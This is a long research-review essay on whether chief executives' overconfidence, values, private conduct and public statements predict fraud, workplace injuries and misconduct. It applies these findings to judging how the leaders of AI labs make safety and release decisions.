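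If McManus is right that Raines believed his own accounts, a leader's eagerness for outside scrutiny is weaker evidence than it seems. Both an honest leader with sound accounts and an overconfident one with bad accounts would welcome an investigation.

Tang, Qian and colleagues (2015) studied large American companies between 2001 and 2010 and also linked hubris in chief executives to fewer socially responsible actions and more irresponsible ones. The link was weaker in companies that depended more on the goodwill of workers, customers and other interested groups.

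### The accident studies

*Safety First! Overconfident CEOs and Reduced Workplace Accidents* (Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and colleagues, 2018) found that companies led by overconfident chief executives had about 2.4% fewer industrial accidents than other companies in the same industry and year, and about 1.3% fewer per employee. The study combined American accident records for 1992 to 2015 with data on chief executives' share options. Its findings suggest that overconfidence does not make leaders careless in general, since their companies would then be expected to have more accidents.

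The proposed explanation is that overconfident leaders overestimate the returns on new plant and research, so they invest more in both. New machinery breaks less often and has better built-in protections, which makes workers safer.

Several other results fit this account. The reduction was 4.4% in accident-prone industries, while there was no reliable difference in safer ones. Overconfidence mattered in companies that were short of cash, where other leaders would have cut investment, but not in those with plenty. It also mattered less after 2002, when the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and new stock exchange rules strengthened boards. Earlier research had found that these reforms curbed overconfident leaders' spending. Investment accounted for part of the relation between overconfidence and accidents when Banerjee and colleagues added it to their model.

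The size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers modelled the logarithm of one plus the number of accidents, and the average company had only 0.22 accidents a year. If the 2.4% comes straight from that model, "one plus accidents" falls from about 1.22 to 1.19, or roughly 13% fewer accidents. If the researchers had already converted it to a change in accidents, an overconfident leader would prevent only 2.4% of them, or about one every 190 years at the average company. The paper's introduction also gives much larger reductions for companies short of money than its results section does.

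The confidence score may also partly reflect how well the company is doing, because the options a leader has kept become more valuable when the share price rises, and a thriving company can afford to be safe. The finding for companies short of cash is evidence against this explanation, though a company can have little cash while its share price is rising.

In *Does CEO overconfidence affect workplace safety?*, Chen, Ofosu and colleagues (2023) reached the opposite conclusion, finding higher rates of workplace injury under overconfident chief executives. Their further analysis suggested that heavier workloads and a poor safety culture were the reasons. The harm was greater where head office made more of the decisions and employee turnover was higher, and smaller where unions were stronger and the company was better governed.

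Both results may be right, because they concern different outcomes. A leader with high hopes for a new factory may buy good machines and then set a production target that exhausts the people who run them. The machines would fail less often, but the workers would strain their backs and miss warnings. This is only a conjecture, since the studies may also differ in their companies, years and statistical controls.

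*Better safe than sorry* (Qian, Balaji and colleagues, 2024) gives some support to the part about workload. It found more employee injuries, through heavier workloads, at firms whose chief executives concentrate on making gains, and fewer at firms whose chief executives concentrate on avoiding losses. However, *Do overconfident CEOs stay out of trouble?* found that overconfident chief executives faced fewer lawsuits from employees, possibly because good relations with staff made it easier to keep investing.

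Banerjee and colleagues found that strong unions offset the benefit of an overconfident leader, while Chen and colleagues found that strong unions reduced the harm. The effect of overconfidence ran in opposite directions in the two studies, but in both it mattered less when someone other than the leader was pressing for safety.

An AI lab could show the same split. An overconfident chief executive might pay for a large safety team and plenty of computing power, expecting the research to produce better products, and then announce a launch date that leaves the team a week to test the model. An outsider who looked only at the budget would think the lab was careful.

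### Does power produce hubris?

David Owen, a doctor and former British foreign secretary, and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson argued in 2009 that a leader's job can itself cause hubris. They called this *hubris syndrome* and listed fourteen symptoms. Seven are also symptoms of narcissistic personality disorder, and two belong to other disorders. The remaining five, such as identifying oneself with the organisation, are unique to the syndrome. Owen and Davidson diagnose it when a leader shows at least three of the fourteen symptoms, including at least one of the unique five.

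Owen and Davidson's main claim is that hubris syndrome appears after someone gains power and the people around him stop setting limits, whereas a personality disorder normally appears by early adulthood. If they are right, an accurate judgment of a founder's character could go out of date. Dario Amodei and his colleagues started Anthropic in 2021 as a small research company. Someone who knew him well then knew him before investors, ministers and journalists courted him.

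The evidence for the syndrome is thin. Owen and Davidson relied on case studies of American presidents and British prime ministers, whom they assessed from a distance. Observers who know how a war or a premiership ended may find hubris in whatever led up to it. The same problem arises with companies. *The Origin of Failure* points out that the evidence for blaming hubris for collapses such as Enron and WorldCom is anecdotal. Power may also reveal hubris instead of creating it. A person who always thought he knew best can act on that belief once nobody can stop him, and in that case his early colleagues might have been able to warn us.

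Larger studies link chief executives' power to both better and worse safety records. Banerjee and colleagues found fewer accidents under chief executives who had been in the job longer, and suggested that such leaders know their companies better, though boards may also have dismissed those whose companies had accidents. *Ruthless Exploiters or Ethical Guardians of the Workforce?* (2021) found fewer injuries and illnesses where the chief executive's power came from expertise, and more where it came from ownership. Among the lab leaders, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk come closest to having power based on ownership.

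Whichever explanation is right, a forecast made early in a leader's career should therefore carry less weight as his power grows. Old stories about his modesty or self-doubt are less useful than knowing who has recently told him he was wrong and what happened to those people. A single psychological screening like the one Watkins suggested could miss a fault that developed five years later.

### Would a hubristic leader release a dangerous model?

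The best evidence links hubris and related traits to large bets on the leader's own judgment, such as expensive takeovers and sudden changes of strategy. There is less evidence linking them to false accounts, and studies of accidents and injuries conflict. None of this research examined a company deciding whether to release a product that could kill people who had never bought it, so any forecast about AI depends on how closely that decision resembles the ones studied.

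When several companies bid for the same takeover target, the winner tends to be the one that most overestimates the target's value. Economists call this the *winner's curse*, and Malmendier and Tate credit Richard Roll with first applying it to overconfident buyers, in 1986. A similar problem can arise when AI labs decide whether to release a model. If five labs have each built a model with the same dangerous ability, and each estimates the danger with some error, the first to release will tend to be the lab that most underestimates it. One overconfident leader can then expose everyone to the risk, even if the other four are careful.

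Suppose a leader releases a model whenever the benefit, *B*, is greater than the probability of disaster, *p*, times the harm, *L*. If *B* is 1 and *L* is 100, a leader who judges risk accurately releases the model when *p* is below 1%. An overconfident leader who thinks every risk is half its true size releases it when *p* is below 2%. They disagree only about models whose true probability of disaster is between 1% and 2%, so a record of sensible decisions in easy cases is weak evidence of which kind of leader a lab has.

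A leader who estimates the risk correctly but cares about only half the harm would also set the limit at 2%. In a takeover, an overconfident chief executive risks their own fortune along with the shareholders'. When a lab releases a model, strangers bear most of the harm, so indifference to them can add to the effect of overconfidence. The takeover studies may therefore understate the danger at an AI lab.

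Feedback can also be slower at an AI lab. Investors marked down the Longholders' deals within three days, and the Longholders still kept making them. A dangerous model may do no visible harm for months, and each month without harm may strengthen the leader's belief that he was right.

False accounts may be the closest match to safety conduct at an AI lab, though the evidence on them is weaker. A safety framework, like an accounting rule, has to leave some things to judgment. Testers may find that a model is close to the level of ability at which stronger safeguards become compulsory, when those safeguards are still a month from completion. A chief executive who is sure the safeguards will work could decide that the model falls just short of that level, and he wouldn't feel that he was breaking a promise. Similarly, an executive who is sure of next year's profits might decide that this year's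 were better than they looked. If McManus's theory applies to AI, a forecaster should worry less about a leader's boasts than about a habit of reading ambiguous results in light of the success he expects.

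## Do a leader's values and private conduct predict harm at work?

A leader who judges a risk correctly may still accept it because other people would bear it. Researchers have tested whether that kind of indifference leads to harm by comparing chief executives' values and private conduct with records of fraud, misconduct and injuries at their companies.

### Selfish and selfless words

The most direct test comes from a working paper on financial fraud at large American companies, *Enhancing and Transcending the Self* by Pichler, Chu and Nadkarni. It uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of values. *Self-enhancement* means caring about power, wealth and success, even at other people's expense. *Self-transcendence* means caring about others, and includes benevolence (concern for the people one deals with) and universalism (concern for everyone). Almost everyone holds all these values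 to some degree, but people differ in which ones they put first when the values conflict.

Chief executives deserve particular attention. Pichler and colleagues cite reviews which found that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator, named the chief executive in 72% of American fraud cases from 1987 to 2007.

The researchers began with 139 companies that the SEC found had falsified their accounts. They kept the 112 that had enough records and whose chief executive had held the job for at least two years before the fraud began. They paired each with a company of similar size, in the same broad industry and year, that had no record of fraud. They then collected about 15,000 words per chief executive from the previous three years of shareholder letters, interviews, investor calls and press releases.

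To score this text, they made a list of words for each kind of value. They took phrases from standard questionnaires, added synonyms from a thesaurus, and asked 29 managers, consultants and academics to sort the results. The final lists had 165 words for self-enhancement, such as "prestige" and "boss", and 173 for self-transcendence, such as "moral" and "duty". A leader's score for each kind of value was the percentage of his words that appeared on that list.

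Pichler and colleagues report their results per *standard deviation*, a measure of how much the leaders typically differed from the average. One standard deviation more selfish language, about 67 extra words in every 10,000, was associated with 2.06 times the odds of fraud. One standard deviation more selfless language, about 27 extra words in every 10,000, was associated with 0.25 times the odds. These figures account for the company's growth, board, pay and other differences, including whether the leader seemed overconfident.

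The odds ratio of 2.06 applies to companies whose shareholders had made no formal proposals about financial performance. It was 2.42 at companies with an average share of such proposals and 4.13 where they were unusually common. Pressure for profits seems to have made selfish values more dangerous. If a lab sells shares to the public, any selfish values its leader holds may therefore become more dangerous too.

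### How solid is the result?

The finding about selfish language is weaker than the odds ratio suggests. Selfish language had a simple correlation with fraud of only 0.03, compared with −0.22 for selfless language. Leaders who used many selfish words also tended to use many selfless ones, so the two associations nearly cancelled out. Selfish language predicted fraud only after the researchers controlled for selfless language and other differences, so knowing only that a chief executive talked a lot about winning would have been almost no help in predicting fraud.

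Low use of moral words was more informative. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen leader from the fraudulent companies would have a lower selfless score than a randomly chosen leader from the others about 63% of the time. Using the score to guess which leader came from a fraudulent company would therefore be better than chance, but often wrong.

The fullest statistical model also estimates 20 effects from only 112 pairs of companies. Models with so many effects and so few cases tend to fit chance patterns in the sample and exaggerate the odds ratios. The usual remedy is to test the model on companies not used to build it, which Pichler and colleagues did not do.

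The word lists also introduce errors. "Force" counts as selfish, so a chief executive who praises his sales force will look slightly more selfish. "Trust" counts as selfless, so a banker who manages trust funds may look more selfless than he is. Pairing companies by industry removes some of these errors, but the study used only twelve industry groups.

The researchers could also count only the frauds that the SEC caught, so some companies in the comparison group may have committed fraud without being caught. If leaders who talk about duty attract less suspicion, their frauds may be caught less often, which would make selfless values look more beneficial than they are.

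### A chance to backdate a sale

Pichler and colleagues then ran two experiments with managers recruited online. The managers filled in a questionnaire about their values, and a week later they imagined running a company whose revenue had fallen short of forecasts. They could record a $260 million sale in the old year, although accounting rules placed it in the new one. Recording it early would earn them a $450,000 bonus. If anyone noticed, the company might have to correct its accounts and some employees could lose their jobs.

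In the first experiment, with 227 managers, those with more selfish values were somewhat more willing to backdate the sale, and those with more selfless values were less willing. A one-point difference in either value went with a difference of about 0.3 points in willingness, on a seven-point scale. Managers who also read that an aggressive hedge fund had bought shares and was demanding better results were almost 0.9 points more willing. The researchers chose at random which managers read this, so it probably caused the increase. They could not assign values at random, so other differences between the managers may explain the link between values and willingness.

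The second experiment examined what 154 managers paid attention to. Before deciding whether to backdate the sale, each manager chose the five most important facts from a list of ten: four about benefits to the manager, four about harm to others, and two neutral. Managers with selfish values picked more of the facts about their own benefit, and managers who picked those facts were more willing to backdate the sale. This largely fits upper echelons theory, but some managers may have made up their minds first and then chosen the facts that justified the decision.

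Other experiments found similar results. In *Responding Destructively in Leadership Situations*, Illies and Reiter-Palmon gave students simulated management problems. Those with self-enhancing values made more destructive choices, defined as choices that harmed members of the organisation or sacrificed its long-term goals for short-term gains. Pulfrey and Butera linked the same values to condoning cheating.

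The experiments may help explain the case of Kenneth Lay, the chief executive of Enron. After the company's fraud came to light, Lay told a television interviewer that nothing had mattered more to him than his integrity, character and values. A jury later convicted him. He may have been lying, but a man who values achievement very highly and pays little attention to distant victims could also do something terrible without feeling that he had betrayed his values.

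### Infidelity, arrests and expensive boats

Character helps with forecasting only if it carries over from one situation to another. Some psychologists doubt that it carries over very far, because they think people mostly follow the norms of the setting they are in. By their account, a man who deceives his wife for years might still be honest with an auditor.

Griffin, Kruger and Maturana (2019) tested this in *Personal infidelity and professional conduct in 4 settings*, using data that hackers released in 2015 from Ashley Madison, a dating site for married people who want affairs. The data covered 36 million accounts, including about a million paying users in the United States. They matched names and billing addresses to people whose professional records they could check.

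| Group with misconduct | Paying users in that group | Paying users among matched colleagues or peers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chicago police officers | 2.9% | 1.3% |
| Financial advisers | 3.3% | 1.4% |
| Defendants in SEC lawsuits, compared with financial advisers | 4.1% | 2.3% |
| Defendants in SEC lawsuits, compared with finance chiefs and chief executives | 4.0% | 1.8% |

Each police officer's match worked in the same district and was similar in age and length of service, and each adviser's match worked for the same firm in the same county. A bad local culture therefore can't easily explain the difference. Griffin and colleagues also found that companies whose chief executive or finance chief used the site were more than twice as likely to misstate their accounts or face a shareholder lawsuit over securities.

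Private dishonesty seems to carry over into work, but looking for it is a poor way to check leaders because the sign is so rare. Only 47 of the 2,654 chief executives in the study were paying users. Among the police officers with misconduct, 97% were not paying users, so an investigator would have learned very little from a clean result.

It is also unclear which trait the payments reveal. A person who arranges an affair with a credit card in his own name is deceiving someone, but he is also being careless. Careless people may break more rules at work, or they may only get caught more often. Griffin and colleagues acknowledge that users of the site may differ from people who are unfaithful without using it.

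In *Executives' "off-the-job" behavior, corporate culture, and financial reporting risk* (2015), Davidson, Dey and Smith used background checks to find out whether chief executives and finance chiefs had any legal record and whether they owned expensive cars, boats or houses. The legal records could include drunk driving, domestic violence or traffic offences.

Executives with a legal record were more likely to commit fraud themselves. Their colleagues were no more likely to commit fraud, and their companies made no more unintentional accounting errors than other companies. Davidson and colleagues think these executives' disregard for rules was personal and did not spread to others at the company.

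Chief executives who owned luxury goods were no more likely to commit fraud, but other insiders at their companies were, and accounting errors were more common there. The gap with other companies widened the longer these chief executives stayed. There was some evidence that over time they appointed finance chiefs with similar tastes, executives' pay came to depend more on the share price, and boards monitored management less closely.

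The second pattern may matter more for an AI lab. A chief executive who would never falsify a test result can still let standards slip until somebody else falsifies one. An outsider who checked only the chief executive's honesty would miss the slipping standards.

Background checks are expensive, so the samples were small. The researchers could again study only the fraud that regulators had found. Companies that already had weak controls may also have attracted extravagant leaders. Later research using the same method has found broadly similar results. An article from the American Association for Physician Leadership describes a decade of studies linking materialism and rule-breaking to suspicious share trading, reporting errors and excessive risk-taking.

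Even a leader's private investments may be informative. A 2018 study of Finnish chief executives, described in strategy+business' *Why your CEO's personal risk taking matters*, found that those with riskier personal portfolios also took more financial risks at work. Here, too, the association was weaker when others could more easily restrain the leader, which was the case when the company had powerful shareholders, the leader had served less than four years, or someone else chaired the board.

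All these researchers used court files, asset records and card payments, and checked everyone in their samples the same way. Gossip about the head of an AI lab is much weaker evidence. Journalists investigate famous people more than obscure ones, so a famous leader's private life will usually seem more troubled.

### Companies that do both good and harm

The largest review of the subject gives only limited support to the idea that good conduct in one part of a leader's life is reassuring in the way that bad conduct may be a warning. *CEO Characteristics and Corporate Social Responsibility and Irresponsibility* (Ozgen, Sim and colleagues, 2026) combined 420 studies and treated companies' responsible and irresponsible acts as separate outcomes.

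Most of the leaders' characteristics were associated with responsible acts, but their links with irresponsible acts were less consistent. For example, companies led by better-educated chief executives did more good but no less harm. Only gender, political connections and liberal politics were linked to responsible and irresponsible acts in opposite directions. This overall pattern agrees with the earlier finding by Wernicke and his co-authors that chief executives accounted for less of the variation in companies' potential problems than in their good deeds.

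Narcissistic leaders did more that was socially responsible and more that was irresponsible. That would explain why narcissism was associated with high ratings for social responsibility, which seemed to count in narcissists' favour. A leader who wants admiration may pay for a hospital wing and also risk the company on a spectacular project that hurts people.

Ozgen and colleagues found that companies that did more good also tended to do more harm. Large companies have more opportunities for both, and more reporters watching them. Some may also do good to make up for earlier harm. Either way, the finding is another reason not to judge a lab by its safety budget. Counting known problems can also mislead, because a lab that tests thoroughly and reports honestly will report more of them than one that doesn't look for them.

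One possible reason for the mixture is *moral licensing*, the tendency of people who have done something good to feel freer to do something bad afterwards. They may feel that their good deeds entitle them to a bad one. Or they may take their record as proof that they are good people, so that a doubtful act seems innocent when they do it.

In *Not-for-profit leaders and corporate misconduct*, Weerasinghe, Chapple and colleagues studied companies listed in Australia between 2010 and 2019. They found more misconduct where the chief executive also held a leadership position in a non-profit organisation, and the association was stronger when board members held such positions too. They offer moral licensing as one explanation.

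Their other explanation is that leaders with two jobs have conflicting priorities. Neither explanation fits another of their results very well. Chief executives with four or more non-profit positions were less likely to be associated with misconduct, although they had the most competing duties and presumably the most moral credit. Weerasinghe and colleagues suggest that these leaders have stronger ethics. That is possible, since four positions take a lot more time than a single charity board seat, which may be accepted as a social courtesy. But few executives hold so many positions, so the reversal could be due to the particular people in this small group. Charities may also prefer the heads of big, well-known companies, whose misconduct is more likely to make the news.

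If moral licensing does affect companies, it is an obvious concern at an AI lab with a mission to protect humanity, whose leaders can tell themselves every day that they are on the right side. A chief executive who has just delayed one model at great expense might feel entitled to hurry the next. Nobody has tested this at AI labs, and a costly delay may instead be a sign of lasting caution. Given that possibility of licensing, though, a forecaster shouldn't assume that the more good deeds a leader has done, the more responsible the next decision will be.

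### Childhood disasters and workplace injuries

Financial misconduct mostly costs people money. Michel Magnan, Yetaotao Qiu and Yu Wang studied physical harm in *Shaped by the Storm*, published in *European Financial Management*. According to Concordia University's *CEOs who have lived through natural disasters tend to prioritize safer workplaces*, they tracked more than 500 chief executives of large American companies between 2002 and 2011. They identified the counties where each executive had lived between the ages of five and fifteen, and the natural disasters that had struck those counties then.

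The researchers wrote in Claims Journal that they counted a leader as having lived through a severe disaster if its economic damage was in the top tenth for their sample. They measured safety by the injuries and illnesses that companies reported to the government per hour worked. After they allowed for other differences, companies whose chief executives had lived through a severe disaster had about 24% fewer injuries.

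Children don't choose to live through a flood, so this is better evidence than most studies of personality offer. If the finding is right, a childhood experience changed how these leaders ran their companies decades later. The researchers think it gave them more empathy and a stronger sense of responsibility for others. They also found that the companies invested more in health and safety programmes and eased excessive workloads. Their tests did not support the idea that the leaders were simply more risk-averse.

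The difference was greatest where the chief executive was powerful relative to the board, where the company faced strong pressure to meet earnings targets, and where unions were weak. Magnan's interpretation is that a powerful chief executive can spend on safety even if the board objects to the cost, whereas a weaker one gives way. In the accident studies of overconfidence, too, the leader mattered less where unions were strong.

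There are reasons to be cautious about the 24%. A tenth of 500 leaders is only about 50 people. The researchers knew which counties had suffered damage, but a child in one of those counties may have been far from the damage. Companies also report their own injuries, and some may underreport them.

Other studies suggest that leaders who lived through disasters as children are not always safer. Bernile, Bhagwat and Rau, in *What doesn't kill you will only make you more risk-loving*, found that chief executives who had been through fatal disasters without seeing the worst consequences ran their companies more aggressively, with more debt and more acquisitions, while those who had seen the worst were more conservative. *Financial reporting consequences of CEOs' early-life exposure to disasters and violent crime* describes a similar pattern in accounting, where reporting gets riskier as exposure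 rises, then safer beyond a certain point.

*How Early Trauma Shapes CEO Risk Appetite for Public Debt* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines borrowing by companies whose CEOs lived through childhood disasters. These companies had 13.6% more public debt and 19.3% less bank debt than others, according to The European's *CEOs who endured childhood disasters show greater appetite for risky debt*. The suggested reason is that these leaders value their independence and dislike outside monitoring, and banks monitor borrowers more closely than thousands of scattered bondholders can.

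Together, these findings suggest that the same leader might protect employees and still resist inspection. At an AI lab, that leader might give the safety team all the time it asked for but refuse access to outside testers. These tendencies would have opposite effects on safety, so a forecaster would have to specify which one they were predicting.

### From fraud and injuries to AI models

Fraud is fairly similar to one kind of bad safety conduct, which is lying about safety. A lab could report a test it never ran, hide a serious incident, or claim that safeguards were working when they weren't. State transparency laws now require some of these disclosures, so a false one can be illegal, much as false accounts are. The evidence about selfless values and past rule-breaking therefore seems relevant here, even though the effects are uncertain and most offenders don't show these signs.

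Many of the most important decisions at a lab don't involve lying, such as whether to release a model after ambiguous tests when a competitor is a few weeks behind. Selfless values may offer less protection in that situation. Pichler and colleagues considered whether a chief executive who cared about others might falsify accounts to save the company and its employees' jobs. They found no sign that selfless values lost their apparent benefit at companies in danger of bankruptcy.

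The head of an AI lab can make a much grander version of that excuse. If a reckless rival would otherwise get ahead, moving quickly can look like a duty to humanity. Amodei's argument for keeping a careful company in the lead can support this conclusion. The argument may be correct, but it could tempt a sincere, selfless leader more than a greedy one, and we can't infer from the fraud studies how such a person would behave.

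Workplace injuries depend on training, equipment and whether people have enough time, and so does the careful testing of a model. Chief executives also seem to affect injuries indirectly. ISHN's *New research links CEO behavior to workplace safety culture, injuries* reports on a study which found that leaders influenced injuries through the organisation's *safety climate*, meaning employees' shared sense of how much safety really counts there. A lab leader who rewards the engineer who stops a launch probably affects the next test in a similar way.

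The comparison doesn't hold for rare disasters. Injuries happen often enough for a company to count them every year and notice an increase. A catastrophe caused by an AI model might happen once or never, so a lab can't track its rate. Preventing frequent accidents also doesn't guarantee preventing rare ones. For example, a refinery can have very few cuts and burns while the valve that prevents an explosion is rusting.

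The victims also differ. Workplace safety protects employees, whom the leader may know, while a dangerous model could hurt strangers on the other side of the world. In Schwartz's terms, protecting employees calls mainly for benevolence, and protecting strangers calls for universalism. Pichler and colleagues combined the two in a single score, but Illies and Reiter-Palmon looked at them separately and found that universalism had more influence on destructive choices. When colleagues describe the head of a lab as kind and loyal, they are mostly describing his benevolence.

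## Can outsiders read character from what leaders say?

The researchers who linked private conduct to fraud could use court files and card payments. Most people judging the head of an AI lab have only interviews, essays and social media posts, and must decide how much to believe them.

### How well people spot a lie

In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, Bond and DePaulo (2006) combined results from 206 documents in which 24,483 people tried to distinguish lies from true statements. In a typical experiment, about 40 people each judged 16 strangers, who spoke for less than a minute. Usually half the statements were lies, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges were right 54% of the time, and even the best group averaged 73%.

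They tended to believe people. They correctly identified 61% of the true statements but only 47% of the lies, so they believed 53% of the lies. Suppose a viewer thinks there is an 80% chance that a chief executive is telling the truth, and then watches him speak. If these rates apply, that chance should rise to about 82% if he seems honest and fall to about 77% if he seems to be lying. The viewer therefore learns almost nothing from his manner, though it may seem informative.

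Experience doesn't seem to help people detect lies. Police officers, judges and psychologists do no better than students, and people who are confident in their judgments are no more accurate. Bond and DePaulo found that speakers look more deceptive when they have a strong motive to be believed. They suggest that listeners expect liars to look tormented, so an honest person worried about being doubted can look like a liar. People also strongly associate lying with seeming incompetent, according to *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011). Both habits would favour a calm, well-rehearsed chief executive over a nervous one.

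Outsiders can watch a lab's leader for hundreds of hours and compare the leader's words with later events, which the judges in these experiments could not do. Bond and DePaulo also left out studies in which the judge already knew the speaker. So 54% may understate how accurately a patient observer can tell lies from truth. But even an observer who caught every lie would miss a leader who is sincerely wrong, as Franklin Raines may have been about Fannie Mae's accounts.

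### Interviews and integrity tests

Employers try hard to judge strangers, and psychologists have checked those judgments against how well the people hired did their jobs. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) sets out corrected estimates, first published in 2022, of the correlation between candidates' scores and their job performance. If both follow bell curves, a correlation *r* means that the higher scorer of two candidates will be the better worker with probability 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π. The last column here gives this probability.

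| Method | Estimate from 1998 | Newer estimate | Chance of picking the better of two |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% |

The older figures were too high because of a statistical correction. If an employer hires only high scorers, the scores of those hired vary little, so the correlation between scores and performance looks weaker than it would among all applicants. Researchers had therefore scaled the correlations up. But about 80% of the studies tested existing employees, whom employers had almost never hired using that test, so most of those studies needed little or no correction.

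An integrity test is a questionnaire about things like a person's past rule-breaking and attitude to theft. Its correlation with job performance varies a lot between workplaces, and would probably be below 0.05 in about one in ten. All these figures are for overall job performance, so they don't measure how well any of the methods detects dishonesty.

A podcast or magazine profile most resembles an unstructured interview, the weakest method in the table, where questions vary by candidate and nobody scores the answers on a common scale. In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same questions, often about what they did in a particular situation. A journalist could do something similar by asking the head of every lab to describe the last time a safety test delayed a launch, then checking each account with the testers. Sackett and colleagues found that methods that sample the work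 tend to predict better than measures of general traits, which suggests that outsiders should ask leaders about past decisions before asking about their principles.

### What people missed at FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2019 and promised to give most of his fortune away. He belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. FTX collapsed in November 2022, after billions of dollars in customer money had gone to his trading firm, Alameda Research. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

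Many of the people Sam Bankman-Fried fooled had far better access to him than the public has to the head of an AI lab. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, had known him for about ten years and advised his charitable fund. The investment firm Sequoia Capital put more than $200 million into his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, and lost it. Bankman-Fried also said many of the right things in public, and testified to Congress in favour of regulating his own industry. After the collapse, he agreed with a Vox journalist that his talk about ethics had partly been a game played for his reputation.

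Some people saw problems early. Several of Alameda's first employees left in 2018 after disputes over how Sam Bankman-Fried ran the firm, and *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that leaders of effective altruism had received repeated warnings about him. The useful information came from people who had worked for him, but it had little effect on people who liked him and shared his ideals.

FTX's collapse made some people who work on AI safety doubt their own judgment of the labs' leaders. Many of them share social circles and concerns with those leaders, as Bankman-Fried's admirers did with him. But we can't estimate from this one case how often friends misjudge a founder, because people rarely write about the founders whose friends were right.

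### Values on a company's website

Judging a company by its stated values is easier to test, because most large companies publish them. In *The Value of Corporate Culture*, Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2013) found that 85% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had a section on values or culture on their websites. About 70% advertised integrity or a similar value, such as honesty or accountability.

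Companies that advertised integrity were no more profitable than others, the stock market didn't value them more highly, and they faced class action lawsuits about as often. Their customers were more satisfied, however. Guiso and colleagues suggest that companies may write these statements mainly for customers, or that many are empty. In an early draft, *The Value of Corporate Values* (2011), they also reported that the values companies advertised did not match those of their employees, or even their managers.

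They then used a survey of more than 400,000 full-time employees at 679 companies, conducted by an institute that ranks employers. One part asked how far employees agreed that their managers kept their word and did business honestly. Companies whose employees agreed more strongly did somewhat better. An increase of one standard deviation in perceived integrity was associated with an increase of 0.19 standard deviations in market value relative to assets, and 0.09 in profitability.

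Such surveys are prone to the *halo effect*, in which a well-paid and contented employee gives the boss high marks for everything. The researchers controlled for answers to statements that had little to do with integrity, such as whether the workplace was physically safe, and the relation remained. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove causation. Success may make managers look honest, and every company in the survey had applied for a place on a list of the best employers. The outcomes were also mostly financial. Even so, employees' anonymous reports of integrity were more closely related to those outcomes than companies' claims of integrity on their websites were.

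MIT Sloan Management Review's *When It Comes to Culture, Does Your Company Walk the Talk?* tested companies' official values against employee reviews rather than profits. The researchers measured how heavily the official values of 444 large companies stressed each of nine common values, including integrity and innovation. A value counted for more if the company listed only a few. They then used reviews on the job site Glassdoor to measure how favourably employees spoke about each value in practice.

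All nine correlations were very weak, and four were negative. The article concludes that there is no correlation between official values and what employees experience. This is slightly too strong, since the results for agility, innovation and respect were statistically significant, though the result for integrity was not. Employees may also judge a company more harshly if it has promised them more, which would hide some real differences.

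The article's examples suggest that a safety charter offers little reassurance. Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Barclays all listed ethics or integrity among their values in the years before their scandals came to light. Boeing's "enduring values" included safety.

### The Business Roundtable statement

Leaders sometimes sign a statement of values themselves, whereas a website may be the work of a marketing department. In August 2019, 181 chief executives signed a statement from the Business Roundtable, an association of the heads of large American companies. They committed to delivering value to all their *stakeholders*, meaning employees, customers, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. Commentators called it a revolution.

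*Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?* (Bebchuk and Tallarita, 2022) reviewed more than 600 documents from 128 of the companies to see what had changed after two years. Most of the companies' governance guidelines still put shareholders first, including most of those revised since the statement. Shareholders at 26 companies proposed steps to carry out the statement, and all 26 companies opposed them. Most replied that signing required no changes. Bebchuk and Tallarita concluded that the statement was "mostly for show".

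*Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* (Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2023) compared 141 signatories with other companies, weighted to resemble them in size and industry. Federal penalty records showed that the signatories had broken environmental and labour laws more often, and their carbon emissions were no lower. These findings count against the defence that signatories had no need to change because they already treated people well. The signatories also didn't improve relative to the other companies after signing, although the study followed them for only a short time.

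Dammann and Lawrence (2024) disagree in *CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*. They found that signatories had higher commercial ratings for environmental and social performance, both when they signed and later. Signatories' ratings for the treatment of employees and communities also improved after they signed, and they were slightly more likely to leave Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

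Much of the disagreement is about what to measure. Raghunandan and Rajgopal also found that raters scored the signatories higher, but they cite evidence that these ratings mostly reflect how much a company discloses, not how often it breaks the law. If so, the ratings mostly measure what companies say about themselves. The finding about Russia is harder to dismiss because leaving cost many companies money, though the difference was small. Penalties are probably the closest match to safety conduct, and the signatories did worse on that measure.

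### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement *cheap talk* when making it costs nothing and breaking it costs nothing either. A *costly signal* is an act that is informative because someone without the trait or intention would find it too expensive to copy. Dammann and Lawrence argue that signing the Roundtable statement was costly in this sense. Their reasoning goes as follows:

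1. Some chief executives share the values in the statement and some don't, and outsiders can't tell which are which.
2. Any of them can benefit from seeming to share those values.
3. A signatory whose later conduct contradicts the statement risks public shame and a reputation for dishonesty.
4. The insincere are more likely to act that way, so they should expect signing to cost them more.
5. Sincere executives are therefore more likely to sign, and a signature is some evidence of sincerity.

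Step 4 depends on whether anyone can recognise a breach. Let *B* be the benefit of signing, *R* the loss of reputation from a public breach and *p* the chance of one. A chief executive who cares only about these things signs if *B* > *p* × *R*.

Suppose *B* is 10 and *R* is 40. If the promise is precise, a sincere leader might have a 10% chance of publicly breaking it through bad luck, and an insincere one a 50% chance. Their expected losses are 4 and 20, and only the first is less than *B*, so only the sincere leader signs. If the promise is so vague that almost nothing would count as breaking it, the chances might fall to 2% and 5%. The expected losses are then 0.8 and 2, so both leaders sign. The companies that told their shareholders the Roundtable statement required no changes were in effect saying it would be very hard to break.

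How much you can learn about leaders' sincerity from a statement depends on how much more likely sincere leaders are to make it than insincere ones. Suppose half of all leaders are sincere, and that 90% of the sincere ones and 60% of the others sign a statement. The probability that a signatory is sincere is then 0.45/(0.45 + 0.30), or 60%. If every leader signs, the probability stays at 50%, however moving the statement is.

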